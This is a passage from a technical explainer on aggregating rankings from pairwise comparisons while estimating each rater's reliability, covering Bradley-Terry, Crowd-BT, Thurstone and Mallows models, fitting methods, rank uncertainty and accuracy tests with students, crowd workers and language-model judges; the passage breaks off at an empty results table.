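Researchers now use scales like these for language models that judge other models' answers. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimated a scale of 3.51 for the judge kimi-k2-thinking-turbo and 0.046 for a version of Llama 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. If two answers are half a point apart on the common scale, the first judge picks the better one about 85% of the time, and the second does so about 51% of the time.

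A language model can also report how strongly it prefers an answer. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use these probabilities in a model they call BT-sigma. Each judge k first compares every pair in both orders, and averaging the two answers removes any preference for the first or second position. If p is the resulting probability that i is better than j, the pair contributes this factor to the likelihood:

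Pᵖ × (1 − P)¹⁻ᵖ, where P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)/σₖ))

A judge with a small σₖ responds sharply to differences in score. Suppose one judge gives A a 95% chance of being better than B and another gives it 60%. A score gap of 2.9 explains both answers if the first judge has a σₖ of 1 and the second has 7.3. The second judge may be noisy, or may order everything perfectly but hedge a lot. Either way, the formula gives that judge a large σₖ and less influence. In practice, a large σₖ does seem to accompany noise, since Qian and colleagues found that judges with a larger σₖ also gave more circular answers.

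Mallows-type models can also account for reliability. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Partition–Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation*, consider long lists in which only some items matter. Each ranker orders the relevant items first and then inserts the background items one by one. The chance that a background item lands in the t-th place from the bottom, counted among the relevant items, is proportional to t^(−γ), where γ measures the ranker's quality. With two relevant items, a ranker with a γ of 2 puts a background item below both of them 73% of the time, while a ranker with a γ of 0, who places it at random, does so a third of the time.

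### Votes that drop out and votes that count in reverse

Some raters are wrong more often than chance. They may be malicious, or they may have misread the instructions and picked the worse item each time. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, built the Crowd-BT model to handle them. It gives each rater k a probability ηₖ of agreeing with the true preference:

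P(i over j) = ηₖ × wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ) + (1 − ηₖ) × wⱼ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

The rater can choose i either by agreeing with a true preference for i or by contradicting a true preference for j. The "true preference" is a random draw from the Bradley-Terry model, so even a rater with an agreement of 1 sometimes picks the lower-scored item.

Suppose the common scores give A an 80% chance of being chosen over B. A rater with an agreement of 0.9 chooses A with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The table also shows two other raters and the case where the scores give A a 20% chance.

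| Rater's agreement | Chooses A if A has an 80% chance | Chooses A if A has a 20% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 2.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.35 |

The ratio measures how strongly a vote for A favours the first set of scores over the second. For the middle rater it is exactly 1, because this rater chooses A half the time whatever the scores are. Each of this rater's votes multiplies the likelihood of every set of scores by the same amount, so the votes don't affect which set comes out best and there is no need to delete them.

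A vote for A from the last rater is evidence that B is better, and it counts as much as a vote for B from the first rater. A rater who is reliably wrong is therefore as useful as one who is reliably right, as long as the analyst knows which is which. When two items are nearly tied, the information in a comparison is proportional to (2η − 1)², which is 0.64 for both of these raters and 0.25 for a rater with an agreement of 0.75.

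A scale that has to be positive can't reverse a vote. With the same pair, a scale of 1 gives A an 80% chance, a scale of 0.5 gives 67% and a scale of 0.1 gives 53%. The chance approaches 50% as the scale shrinks but never falls below it. To reach the last rater's 26%, the scale would have to be about −0.75. If the model allows only positive values, the closest fit for this rater is a scale near zero, which discards useful information along with the errors. Chen and colleagues made this objection to an earlier model that described rater quality only by a variance. It also applies to personal error widths and to the coin-toss model of Aczel and colleagues, which is Crowd-BT limited to agreements of at least one half (q equals 2η − 1).

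Jin and colleagues therefore allow negative scales, so that the sign shows whether a rater is trustworthy and the size shows how accurate the rater is. Shejole and colleagues let the scale run from −1 to 1. But negative scales make the ranking ambiguous. If we reverse the signs of all the scores and all the scales, every probability stays the same but the ranking turns upside down, so we can't tell from the data which version is right. Jin and colleagues start their calculation with every scale at 1, which amounts to assuming that most raters are trustworthy. Chen and colleagues likewise start from full agreement, and suggest testing raters on a few questions with known answers if there is reason to doubt that assumption.

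Whether to allow reversal depends on who the raters are. Xu and colleagues keep their scales positive because they think language-model judges are rarely adversarial and differ mainly in how well they notice small differences. Reversal is also hard to justify for matters of taste. If most raters like long answers, Crowd-BT could count the votes of a rater who prefers short answers as votes for long ones.

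### Slips and vague judgement

Crowd-BT and the scale models also make different predictions for easy pairs. When the common scores give A an 80% chance, a rater with a scale of 0.75 and a rater with an agreement of 0.9 both choose A about 74% of the time. When the common scores give A a 99.9% chance, the first rater gets it wrong about once in 180 comparisons. The second still gets it wrong once in ten, because a rater in Crowd-BT contradicts the true preference at the same rate on every pair.

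Crowd-BT therefore describes a rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button more naturally, while a scale suits one whose judgement is a bit vague. Under a scale model, one wrong answer on an obvious pair is so improbable that it can lower the estimated reliability of an otherwise careful rater. Crowd-BT allows for occasional slips, so the same mistake can have less effect.

Under either model, easy pairs reveal more about a rater than hard ones. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a paper on language-model judges, explains why for the Bradley-Terry model. If two items have nearly equal scores, the model gives both answers nearly equal probability, so it is not unusual for a judge to change its answer. A wrong answer on a pair with very different scores is strong evidence of a poor judge. A simple agreement rate ignores this difference because it counts all pairs equally.

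Crowd-BT is also harder to extend to longer rankings. Pan, Han and Tsang (2018), in *Stagewise learning for noisy k-ary preferences*, warn that splitting each ranking into pairs and treating them as independent can give estimates that stay wrong no matter how much data is collected. Modeling every way a worker could scramble the true order of six items would take 720 probabilities for each worker. The paper's model instead treats a ranking as a series of choices, as Plackett-Luce does. At each step, any of several items might be the true best of those left, with probabilities that depend on the worker.

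### How agreement reveals expertise

None of these models needs an answer key, which may seem surprising. A small example with three raters shows how it can work. Suppose they judge the same long list of equally difficult pairs, each is right with some fixed probability, and their errors are independent. Let e be a rater's edge over guessing, defined as twice the probability of being right, minus 1. A coin-tosser has an edge of 0, and a perfect rater has an edge of 1. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra gives

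2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = e₁ × e₂

Say that raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the pairs, raters 1 and 3 on 58%, and raters 2 and 3 on 56%. The products of their edges are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives e₁² = 0.64, so rater 1 has an edge of 0.8 and is right 90% of the time. Rater 2 comes out at 80% and rater 3 at 60%. (The square root could also be −0.8, which is the sign ambiguity again.)

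The same reasoning is stronger for full rankings, because raters rarely agree by chance. If two people each order ten items at random, their rankings will be within five neighbouring swaps of each other about once in 2,100 tries. Lee and colleagues found a cluster of students who ordered a list of films by release date very similarly. The students had worked separately, so they most likely all knew roughly when the films came out. The model fits this pattern by setting the latent scores to match the cluster's ordering and giving its members narrow error widths.

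Raters with narrow widths then have more influence on the scores. For pairs that are nearly tied, the information in one comparison is proportional to 1/σⱼ², so a rater with half the width counts as much as four raters. Three raters with a width of 0.5 therefore outweigh ten with a width of 1. A small group that agrees closely can overrule a larger one whose answers are scattered, whereas the Borda count never gives raters extra weight for agreeing closely.

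The scores and the weights depend on each other, so they have to be estimated together. One step of the method of Aczel and colleagues shows how agreement changes a rater's weight. Suppose a rater's current quality is 0.8, and the current scores give one item in each pair an 80% chance of being picked in a real judgement. If the rater picks that item, the probability that the answer was a real judgement and not a coin toss is 0.64/0.74, or 86%. If the rater picks the other item, it is 0.16/0.26, or 62%. Leaving aside the prior, the new quality is the average of these probabilities over all the rater's answers. A rater who picks the favoured item 74% of the time, the rate the model predicts for a quality of 0.8, stays at 0.8. One who always picks it rises to 0.86, and one who picks it half the time falls to 0.74. The method then updates the scores with the new weights and repeats.

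The reliability estimates compare raters with one another. Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, note that a rater's error width can help pick out the best-informed people in a large pool but doesn't measure how accurate they are in absolute terms. Xu and colleagues add that a judge's scale measures how closely the judge follows the ranking the model has learned, which isn't the same as being correct.

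### What the inference assumes

Learning reliability from agreement rests on three main assumptions. The first is that raters' errors are independent given the true order. If raters 2 and 3 in the example had copied each other, and each was right 60% of the time, the same arithmetic would put both at 100% and cut the estimate for rater 1 from 90% to 58%. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), which covers labelling tasks in general, notes that annotators who collude can do particular damage to methods that assume independence. Errors can also be linked without any cheating. Language models from the same family may share a bias, a problem that Xu and colleagues leave to future work.

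The second assumption is that there is one common order. Lee and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the method is unlikely to work if most people's knowledge is wrong in the same way, or if several answers are justified, as when different cultures have different beliefs. Even the film task showed signs of a second, smaller cluster of people with its own order. A model with one common order treats the people in such a cluster as inaccurate, however carefully they answered. The usual remedy is a mixture model, which allows several central orders and estimates which one each rater follows.

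The third assumption is that a rater's reliability stays the same across items and over time. With one number per rater, a film buff who knows nothing about rivers gets a reliability averaged over both topics, and a worker who gets tired after an hour has the same weight at the end as at the start. Aczel and colleagues' coin toss allows for lapses, but only at a constant rate.

Several extensions relax this last assumption:

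- **Reliability by topic or criterion.** Qian and colleagues tried a separate σₖ for each quality that a judge was assessing, such as fluency or relevance. It made little difference, so they think one number per judge is usually enough.
- **Reliability that depends on the question.** Xu and colleagues suggest letting a judge's scale vary with features of the question, and give a first illustration using its length.
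- **Item difficulty.** A model can combine a width for each item with a width for each rater. Item-response theory, which psychologists use to estimate the difficulty of test questions and the ability of the people who take the test, offers ready-made ways to do this.
- **Position in the ranking.** Zhu and colleagues describe a version of the Mallows model from 1986 in which the decay changes from one place in the ranking to the next, so that raters can be careful about their top choices and careless lower down. They consider it too flexible in many cases.
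- **Bias towards a group of items.** Shejole and colleagues describe a model called BARP, which adds a personal bonus or penalty to the scores of all items in a group. A rater can then be precise but partial.

All of these need more data from each rater. In one dataset, Chen and colleagues collected 12,728 comparisons of the reading difficulty of English texts from 624 workers, or about 20 each. Estimating a separate reliability for each of five topics would leave about four comparisons per estimate. Lee and colleagues (2012) suggest a compromise for related tasks, such as ranking US cities and world cities by population, in which each person has a single error width for the whole subject, estimated from all the tasks.

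## Fitting the model and reading its output

Fitting a model means finding the latent scores, and any rater parameters, that best explain the answers. The analyst has to prepare for datasets that many sets of scores fit equally well, and for datasets that have no best-fitting scores.

### Fixing the zero point and the unit

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 103, 102 and 101, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The usual remedy is to require the scores to add up to zero, so that the weights (the exponentials of the scores) have a geometric mean of 1. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, points out that a weight then equals the odds of beating an average item, so an item with a weight of 3 beats an average one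 75% of the time. Another option is to set one item's score to zero and measure the others relative to it.

If each rater also has a scale that multiplies the score differences, the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every score and halving every scale leaves the probabilities unchanged. Xu and colleagues proved that the shift and the common rescaling are the only such ambiguities, provided the items don't all have the same score. They fix the unit by setting the geometric mean of the judges' scales to 1. The scale of 3.51 for the judge kimi-k2-thinking-turbo is therefore about three and a half times the geometric mean for the eight judges in that pool, and it could change with a different set of judges.

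Thurstone models need a similar convention because only the ratio of score differences to error widths affects the rankings. *GIBBSTHUR*, a program that estimates breeding values from competition results, requires the user to set the residual variance in advance. Crowd-BT needs only a zero point because a rater's probability of agreement doesn't multiply the score differences.

### When there is no best fit

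Suppose A beats B in all ten of their comparisons. If A's weight is 10 times B's, the model gives this result a probability of 39%. A ratio of 100 raises the probability to 91%, and a ratio of 1,000 raises it to 99%. The probability keeps rising as the ratio grows, so the maximum likelihood estimate of A's score is infinite. The same happens to any item that never loses, and an item that never wins gets a score of minus infinity.

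Groups of items can cause the same problem. In an example from Chen and colleagues, A and B have each beaten the other, and so have C and D. The only results between the two groups are a win for A over C and a win for B over D. Raising the scores of A and B together while lowering those of C and D together makes these two wins more probable without changing the probabilities of the results within each group, so the two groups' scores move apart without limit.

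To check for this, we can draw a graph with an arrow from the loser to the winner of each comparison. The graph is strongly connected if we can follow arrows from any item to any other. This means that however we split the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) credit Ford with proving in 1957 that the scores are finite and unique if and only if the graph is strongly connected. Disagreement between raters helps because it adds arrows in both directions.

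Dropping items can make the graph strongly connected. Newman removed three of 66 vervet monkeys from a dataset on dominance for this reason. This is fine for testing an algorithm, but the removed items may be the best or worst, which are often the ones the analyst cares about.

### Virtual comparisons

A prior solves the problem without dropping anything. Newman assumes that, before any data are seen, an item's chance of beating an average item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to adding two virtual comparisons for each item, one win and one loss against an imaginary item with a weight of 1. Every item then has a path to every other through the imaginary one, so the graph is strongly connected. The imaginary item's fixed weight also sets the zero point. In the example where A beats B ten times out of ten, A's weight becomes 4.0 and B's 0.25, which gives A a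 94% chance of winning the next comparison.

Chen and colleagues do the same in Crowd-BT, using a perfectly reliable imaginary rater and an adjustable weight on the virtual results. A small enough weight leaves the ranking unchanged if the data already had a finite best fit. In their simulations, a larger weight worked better when raters had compared fewer distinct pairs. *Ranking with Confidence for Large Scale Comparison Data* (Valdeira and Soares, 2022) instead penalises large squared scores, which also keeps the scores finite.

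None of these methods can supply missing information. If nobody has compared any item in one group with any item in another, the virtual comparisons centre both groups on the same average. The combined ranking then looks complete, but it depends on the assumption that the two groups are equally good on average.

### A fit by hand

Suppose raters compare three items, A, B and C, with ten comparisons per pair. A beats B 7–3, A beats C 8–2 and B beats C 6–4, which gives A 15 wins, B 9 and C 6. The graph is strongly connected because every item has beaten every other at least once.

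The standard method, which also goes back to Zermelo, starts from any positive weights and repeats one step:

new weight = old weight × actual wins / expected wins

An item's expected wins are the number of wins predicted by the current weights. If all the weights start at 1, every item should win half of its 20 comparisons. A has won 15 instead of 10, so its weight becomes 1.5, and the weights of B and C become 0.9 and 0.6. With these weights, A should beat B 62.5% of the time and C 71.4% of the time. Its expected wins are now 13.4, still fewer than 15, so its weight rises again, to 1.5 × 15/13.4 = 1.68.

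| Pass | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 66.9% |
| 3 | 1.76 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 69.0% |
| 8 | 1.84 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 70.8% |
| Final | 1.84 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 70.9% |

Rescaling the final weights to a geometric mean of 1 gives 2.10, 0.86 and 0.55, or scores of 0.74, −0.15 and −0.59. The fitted probabilities are 71% for A over B, 79% for A over C and 61% for B over C, compared with observed rates of 70%, 80% and 60%. The model can't match all three observed rates, because two score differences determine all three probabilities, but it matches each item's total number of wins. Adding Newman's virtual comparisons would lower the 71% to about 69%.

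Sorting the items by wins would have given the same order here, since raters compared every pair equally often. The model is more useful when items face different opponents, because it gives more credit for beating strong ones. If raters can declare a tie, the simplest approach is to count it as half a win for each item.

The likelihood has only one peak when the graph is strongly connected, so the starting weights don't affect the result. In practice, the program stops when the weights barely change between passes. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark generator for language-model judges, stops when no weight moves by more than a millionth, or after 1,000 passes.

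Zermelo's method can be slow on large datasets. Newman rearranged the same equation into a different update:

new weight of i = Σⱼ [wins of i over j × wⱼ/(wᵢ + wⱼ)] / Σⱼ [wins of j over i × 1/(wᵢ + wⱼ)]

On simulated data with 1,000 items and 50,000 comparisons, this took an average of 12 passes, compared with 1,270 for Zermelo's method. On real data, where raters judged which of two photographed people looked older, it took 22 passes instead of 911. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) extends the idea to comparisons of several items at once and reports that it needs 5 to 400 times fewer passes.

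Han, Lu and Xu (2026) showed in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that Newman's method can fail to converge if every weight is computed from the previous pass's values, as in the table. Newman instead updates one weight at a time and uses each new value immediately. On the three-item example, this brings the chance that A beats B within a tenth of a percentage point of its final value after three passes, compared with eight for Zermelo's method.

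### When the raters' reliabilities are unknown too

Chen and colleagues fit Crowd-BT by alternating between the scores and the reliabilities, as Aczel and colleagues do with their coin-toss model. Each round holds one set fixed while finding the best values for the other, and the rounds repeat until neither set changes. Xu and colleagues adjust the scores and the judges' scales together in small steps, using the logarithm of each scale so that the scale stays positive.

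The likelihood no longer has a single peak. Crowd-BT has the same ambiguity as models with negative scales, because reversing the ranking and replacing every agreement η with 1 − η leaves the likelihood unchanged. Virtual comparisons don't resolve this ambiguity, because each item has one virtual win and one virtual loss.

There can be other peaks as well. Suppose six raters follow one order and four follow an unrelated one. If the fit starts with higher reliabilities for the six, the scores come to match their order, the four look like guessers, and their influence falls further in the next round. A fit that starts with higher reliabilities for the four can end up matching their order instead. Each result is a local optimum, meaning no small change to the scores or the reliabilities improves it.

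The starting point therefore acts as an assumption about which raters to believe. Chen and colleagues prefer starting from full agreement to using many random starts because it uses the analyst's existing belief that the raters are better than guessers on average. When they test raters on questions with known answers instead, they set each rater's starting agreement to the share answered correctly. In their simulations with mostly bad raters, starting from full agreement produced a badly wrong ranking, while a start based on five known pairs avoided this. When no expert is available, they suggest treating a pair as known if more than ten raters have judged it and at least 90% agree. But that assumes the majority is right, so it can't help if most raters share the same mistake.

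Reliability estimates can also go to extremes. In the reading-difficulty data, Chen and colleagues estimated that about half of the workers were perfectly reliable, although workers gave only about 20 answers each on average. In a scale model, a rater who always picks the higher-scored item can get an infinite scale, for the same reason that an unbeaten item gets an infinite score. A prior on the rater parameters prevents this.

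### Sampling when the likelihood is hard to compute

Thurstone models of full rankings are harder to fit because of the integral over each rater's impressions. Sampling methods avoid it by treating the impressions as unknowns to estimate along with the other parameters. A rater's impressions completely determine the ranking, which lists the items in order of impression. *Bayesian Thurstonian IRT Modeling*, which applies the model to questionnaires, writes the answer to each paired comparison as a fixed function of the two hidden values.

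Gibbs sampling, a common method for fitting the model, redraws one unknown at a time. Suppose a rater ranked B first, A second and C third, and the current guesses at this rater's impressions are 1.4 for B, 0.9 for A and −0.2 for C. To redraw A's value, the method draws from the normal distribution centered on A's current score but accepts only values between −0.2 and 1.4, since any other value would contradict the rater's ranking. After redrawing every impression for every rater, it draws new item scores that fit the impressions, then new error widths, and starts again. After many rounds, the sets of scores it draws are a sample from the posterior.

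Lee and colleagues fitted their model with an error width for each rater in this way, using the program JAGS. They ran four separate chains, discarded the first 10,000 rounds of each because these still depend on the starting values, and then kept every tenth round until they had 1,000 samples per chain. If the chains give different results, they haven't run long enough. *Bayesian paired comparison with the bpcs package* describes software that uses Hamiltonian sampling instead, which is more efficient when successive samples are strongly correlated.

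Mallows models have no hidden impressions, but they have too many possible central rankings to check one by one. Vitelli and colleagues explore them with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. Each step picks an item at random, moves it a few places up or down, and shifts the items in between to make room. The algorithm normally accepts the new order if it is closer to the raters' rankings, and only sometimes if it is further away.

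In the earlier example, three raters answered ABCD, ABDC and BACD, with each pair correct 80% of the time. If the current order is ABCD, at a total distance of 2, the algorithm might propose BACD, at a total distance of 3. One extra reversed pair makes the data a quarter as probable, so the algorithm accepts the move with probability 1/4. In the long run, it spends about 63% of its time at ABCD and 16% at BACD, which match the posterior probabilities calculated earlier. Some longer moves need a correction because the algorithm is more likely to propose them in one direction than in the other. A separate step updates the decay parameter when it is unknown.

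### Reporting uncertainty

Each sample from the posterior implies a complete order of the items, so the analyst can answer many questions by counting samples. The probability that A precedes B is the share of samples in which it does, about 80% for the three raters above. The probability that an item is in the top five is the share of samples that place it there. These probabilities also show how certain each part of the order is, which a single list does not. When Lee and colleagues asked 26 people to put 44 US presidents in order of office, the fitted model made it almost certain that Washington came first but much less certain whether Nixon came before Ford.

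In the Bradley-Terry example, the scores of B and C differ by 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.55. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.64 to 1.52, so the data can't rule out that C is better. With no prior preference for any order, a normal approximation gives ABC a probability of 73%, ACB 20% and BAC 5%. The other three orders share the remaining 1% or so. Adding up these probabilities shows where each item might belong:

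| Item | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| B | 6% | 73% | 21% |
| C | 1% | 20% | 79% |

The analyst can turn this into rank intervals, each the shortest range of places that has at least a 90% probability. A's interval is first place alone, while B and C each have an interval from second to third. These intervals describe the result better than the list A, B, C. If the win rates stayed the same, the analyst would need about six times as many comparisons for the 95% interval for the difference between B and C to exclude zero.

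Two of the probabilities in this example are easy to confuse. There is a 61% chance that the next rater prefers B to C, and a 79% chance that B's score is higher than C's. More data would push the second figure towards 0 or 100%, but the first would stay near 61% if raters really do prefer B to C about that often.

Rank intervals are particularly useful for leaderboards. When Xu and colleagues ranked older chatbots using ten language-model judges, GPT-4 came first with a score of 0.728 and Claude-v1 second with 0.725. The 95% intervals extended about 0.21 either side of each score, so the data provide almost no evidence about which was better. Score intervals don't convert directly into rank intervals, because an item's rank also depends on every other item's score. Fang and colleagues describe bootstrap methods designed for ranks.

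All of these intervals depend on the model being right. Xu and colleagues simulated judges of differing reliability and fitted both their model and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The 95% intervals from their model contained the true score about 95% of the time. The ordinary model's intervals contained it less often, and even less often with more data, because the intervals narrowed around scores that stayed biased.

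Correlated errors also make intervals too narrow. *RankJudge* rates judges by treating each test question, a pair of conversations, as an opponent that a judge can beat. Many judges can get the same ambiguous question wrong, so their failures on it are not independent evidence. The benchmark therefore uses a "sandwich" variance estimate, which accounts for correlation between answers to the same question.

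### Choosing the next comparison

An analyst who is still collecting answers can choose which pair to show to which rater. The analyst learns little about the order of two items by showing a pair already known to be far apart, or by showing a close pair to a rater who guesses.

For each new question, Chen and colleagues choose the pair of items and the rater with the highest expected information gain. They describe the current belief about each item's score with a normal distribution, and the belief about each rater's agreement with a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. For every combination of a pair and a rater, they calculate how much each of the two possible answers would change these distributions, then average the two changes, weighted by the probability of each answer. With 100 items and 100 raters, they have to check 495,000 combinations for each question, although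 a computer can check many of them in parallel.

Suppose two items have the same expected score, each with a variance of 1. If a rater with an expected agreement of 0.9 picks the first item, that item's expected score rises by about 0.4 and the second's falls by the same amount. The same answer from a rater at 0.5 changes neither score, and from a rater at 0.1 it lowers the first score and raises the second by about 0.4. None of these answers changes the rater's own expected agreement, because the two items were equally likely to be better. To learn about a rater, the analyst has to ask about a pair whose order is already fairly certain, and the answer then adds little information about the items.

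The method therefore includes a weight that sets how much it values learning about raters. A weight of 1 gives the standard measure of information gain, and 0 ignores rater quality. Chen and colleagues found that values between 5 and 10 usually worked much better than either, because testing raters early keeps later questions from going to bad ones. They suggest 5 for a small budget and 10 for a larger one, or starting high and halving the weight after each quarter of the budget. When nearly all the raters were good, testing them wasted questions, and a weight of 0 or 1 did best.

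Developers collecting human feedback on AI systems commonly pair responses at random. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compares this with other ways of choosing pairs in a simulation of 100 items. The best method, Swiss InfoGain, works in rounds like a chess tournament and favours pairs with close to even odds. With about 550 comparisons, only Swiss InfoGain and an ordinary Swiss tournament consistently beat a Bradley-Terry fit to random pairs. Swiss InfoGain stopped after fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and the random method needed more than 17,500 to overtake it.

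A saving of 86% is hard to explain by the choice of pairs alone. The information in a comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first item wins, and it can't exceed 0.25. Leaving ties aside, random pairs in this simulation would average about 0.17, so perfectly even pairs should save only roughly a third of the comparisons. Some of the gap probably comes from how each method turns answers into scores. The simulation also had no differences between raters, so it can't show how well these schemes handle unreliable raters.

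Choosing pairs as the answers come in has practical drawbacks too. Developers can prepare random pairs in advance, but in a Swiss tournament each round's pairs depend on the results of the previous round. Valdeira and Soares note that some analysts can't choose pairs. Their method takes the comparisons as given, and on real data it matched the accuracy of active methods with less computing time. Adaptive choice also complicates the confidence intervals, because the usual formulas assume that earlier answers didn't influence which pairs the raters saw. Xu and colleagues leave the theory for that case to future work.

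## How accurate the aggregate is when the correct order is known

Raters can agree closely and still be wrong, so testing an aggregate's accuracy requires an answer key. Several research groups have run such tests with students, paid online workers and language models. In these studies, modeling the raters often gave a better order than methods that treat all raters alike, such as the Borda count or a plain Bradley-Terry fit, but usually by a small margin.

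### Students ordering facts from memory

The student ordering tasks of Steyvers and colleagues allow a direct comparison of their generative models with the Borda count. Over the 17 tasks, students' orders were on average a Kendall distance of 13.3 from the correct order, compared with 22.5 for random orders. The table compares the Thurstone and Mallows models (both with the guessing switch) to two simpler methods.

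| Method | Mean distance from the truth | Tasks exactly right | Students matched or beaten, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thurstone with guessers | 7.29 | 0 | 84.8% |
| Mallows with guessers | 7.29 | 0 | 85.1% |
| Borda count | 7.47 | 0 | 85.3% |
| Most common order | 9.67 | 2 | 68.2% |

The student with the best overall record averaged a distance of 7.8. Both models did slightly better, which is a good result because they don't use the answer key needed to identify that student. But the Borda count also did better, with a total distance of 127 over all 17 tasks, only three more than either model's. The Thurstone model was closer to the truth on seven tasks and the Borda count on six, with four ties. Steyvers and colleagues concluded that neither model outperformed the Borda count.

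The averages don't show that each method beat the other by a wide margin on some topics. The Thurstone model did much better on US cities by population (a distance of 7 against 12) and on the Ten Commandments (8 against 12). The Borda count did much better on American football teams by Super Bowl appearances (10 against 16) and somewhat better on the hardness of materials (11 against 14).

The guessing switch suits the Ten Commandments task, where a large group of people appeared to guess. On the Super Bowl task, the average student's distance was 18.6, not far from chance. When so few people know the answer, those who agree most closely may share a mistake. Lee and colleagues suggest that people who know little about basketball might rank teams by city size or by how familiar the name is. If many students ranked football teams in a similar way, a model that weights people by their agreement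 with others would have given those students more weight. With so few tasks, though, the differences could also be luck.

Lee and colleagues later tested their Thurstone model, which gives each rater a personal error width, on 23 data sets. Most of these came from the same student tasks, some with extra participants, so this was only partly a new test. The added data sets included the task with 44 US presidents and four prediction tasks. Participants predicted the order of the 32 teams in the National Football League, the teams in each of the two basketball conferences, and the 21 contestants on a season of the reality show *Survivor*.

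Both the model and the Borda count typically beat 80% to 90% of the participants. The model was usually a little closer to the truth than the Borda count, but Lee and colleagues call the evidence for its advantage "far from definitive". The advantage was clearest in the four prediction tasks, where most individuals did little better than chance. The model beat the Borda count on all four and beat every participant on the football task. But four tasks is a small sample, and in two of them the same group of people made predictions about two halves of one basketball league.

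Any advantage probably comes from weighting the raters rather than from the Thurstone model in particular. Lee and colleagues expect a Borda count would perform about as well if it gave more weight to raters whose rankings were close to the group's.

The model was more impressive at identifying who knew the most. For the 44 presidents, its estimates of people's error widths correlated at 0.95 with how far their rankings actually were from the correct order. Many of the correlations on the other general-knowledge tasks were above 0.90, and the lowest was 0.47, for the hardness of materials. Three of the prediction tasks had correlations near 0.85, but the *Survivor* task had only 0.48.

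These correlations depend on how good the group's order is, because the model estimates people's expertise from how close their rankings are to it. On the hardness task, every aggregate in the earlier study was at least 11 pairs away from the correct order, so closeness to the consensus was a weaker sign of accuracy. The expertise estimates are therefore least dependable when the group is wrong, and an analyst without an answer key may not know that it is wrong.

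### Online workers comparing texts and pictures

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on their 12,728 comparisons of reading difficulty. Online workers compared passages from 491 texts with known reading levels from 1 to 12, and each worker gave at most 40 answers. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs with different reading levels that the fitted scores put in the right order, so guessing would score about 0.5.

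Crowd-BT scored 0.698, a Bradley-Terry model with a separate noise level for each worker scored 0.686, and plain Bradley-Terry scored 0.682. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores gave the worst result, 0.669. The majority vote discards the margin, so a 3–2 vote counts as much as a 5–0 vote.

Crowd-BT was more accurate than plain Bradley-Terry with all five weights that Chen and colleagues tried for the virtual comparisons, but its lead fell from 1.6 percentage points to 0.6 at the heaviest weight. The gain was small partly because the workers were fairly good at this task, which left few bad answers to discount. Each worker also gave only about 20 answers, which is not much data for estimating reliability.

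Choosing the questions well made a bigger difference than weighting the answers. Chen and colleagues counted how many comparisons it took to reach 98% of the best accuracy that any of their one-answer-at-a-time methods achieved with all the data. Random questions took 7,250 comparisons, while their method of choosing both the pair and the worker took 1,400 at its best setting.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, used 490 texts from the same collection but simulated the workers' answers. They measured accuracy with Kendall's correlation, which rescales the Kendall distance so that 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. The best reliability-aware fits reached 0.375, compared with 0.354 for Crowd-BT and 0.340 for plain Bradley-Terry. Another fit, which gave each worker a separate precision, scored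 0.339, almost the same as the plain Thurstone model's 0.338. Adding reliability parameters therefore doesn't guarantee a better order, even when the simulated workers differ.

Xie and colleagues mainly aimed to combine human judgements with the scores of a predictive program. Their method estimates an order from people's comparisons, then changes the program's scores as little as possible to make them follow that order. In the simulation, the program's scores alone had a correlation of 0.399 with the truth. Combining them with the best order estimated from people's comparisons raised this to 0.410, but combining them with the less accurate plain Bradley-Terry order lowered it to 0.373.

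They also tried the method on real answers from 300 people who had compared 30 pictures by their number of dots. The program counted the dots in damaged copies of the pictures. The people's order and the program's order each had a correlation of about 0.92 with the true order, and the combined orders had correlations between 0.934 and 0.943. All of these combinations used reliability-aware fits, so the improvement shows the benefit of adding a second source of information, not of weighting the people by reliability.

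### Panels of language models

Tests of language-model judges usually treat human ratings as the correct order. Human ratings are a less reliable answer key than a list of presidents, because human raters make errors too. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, shows that if these errors are independent of the judges' errors, they reduce every method's correlation with the key by the same factor. The better methods still score higher, but the gaps between methods look smaller than they are.

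Qian and colleagues tested BT-sigma with eight small open-weight models as judges. The SummEval benchmark has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, and Topical-Chat has 60 conversations with six possible replies each. Every judge compared every pair of summaries or replies on four qualities, such as coherence. The table shows Spearman correlations with the human ratings. A Spearman correlation compares items' positions in two rankings and equals 1 when the rankings match.

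| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
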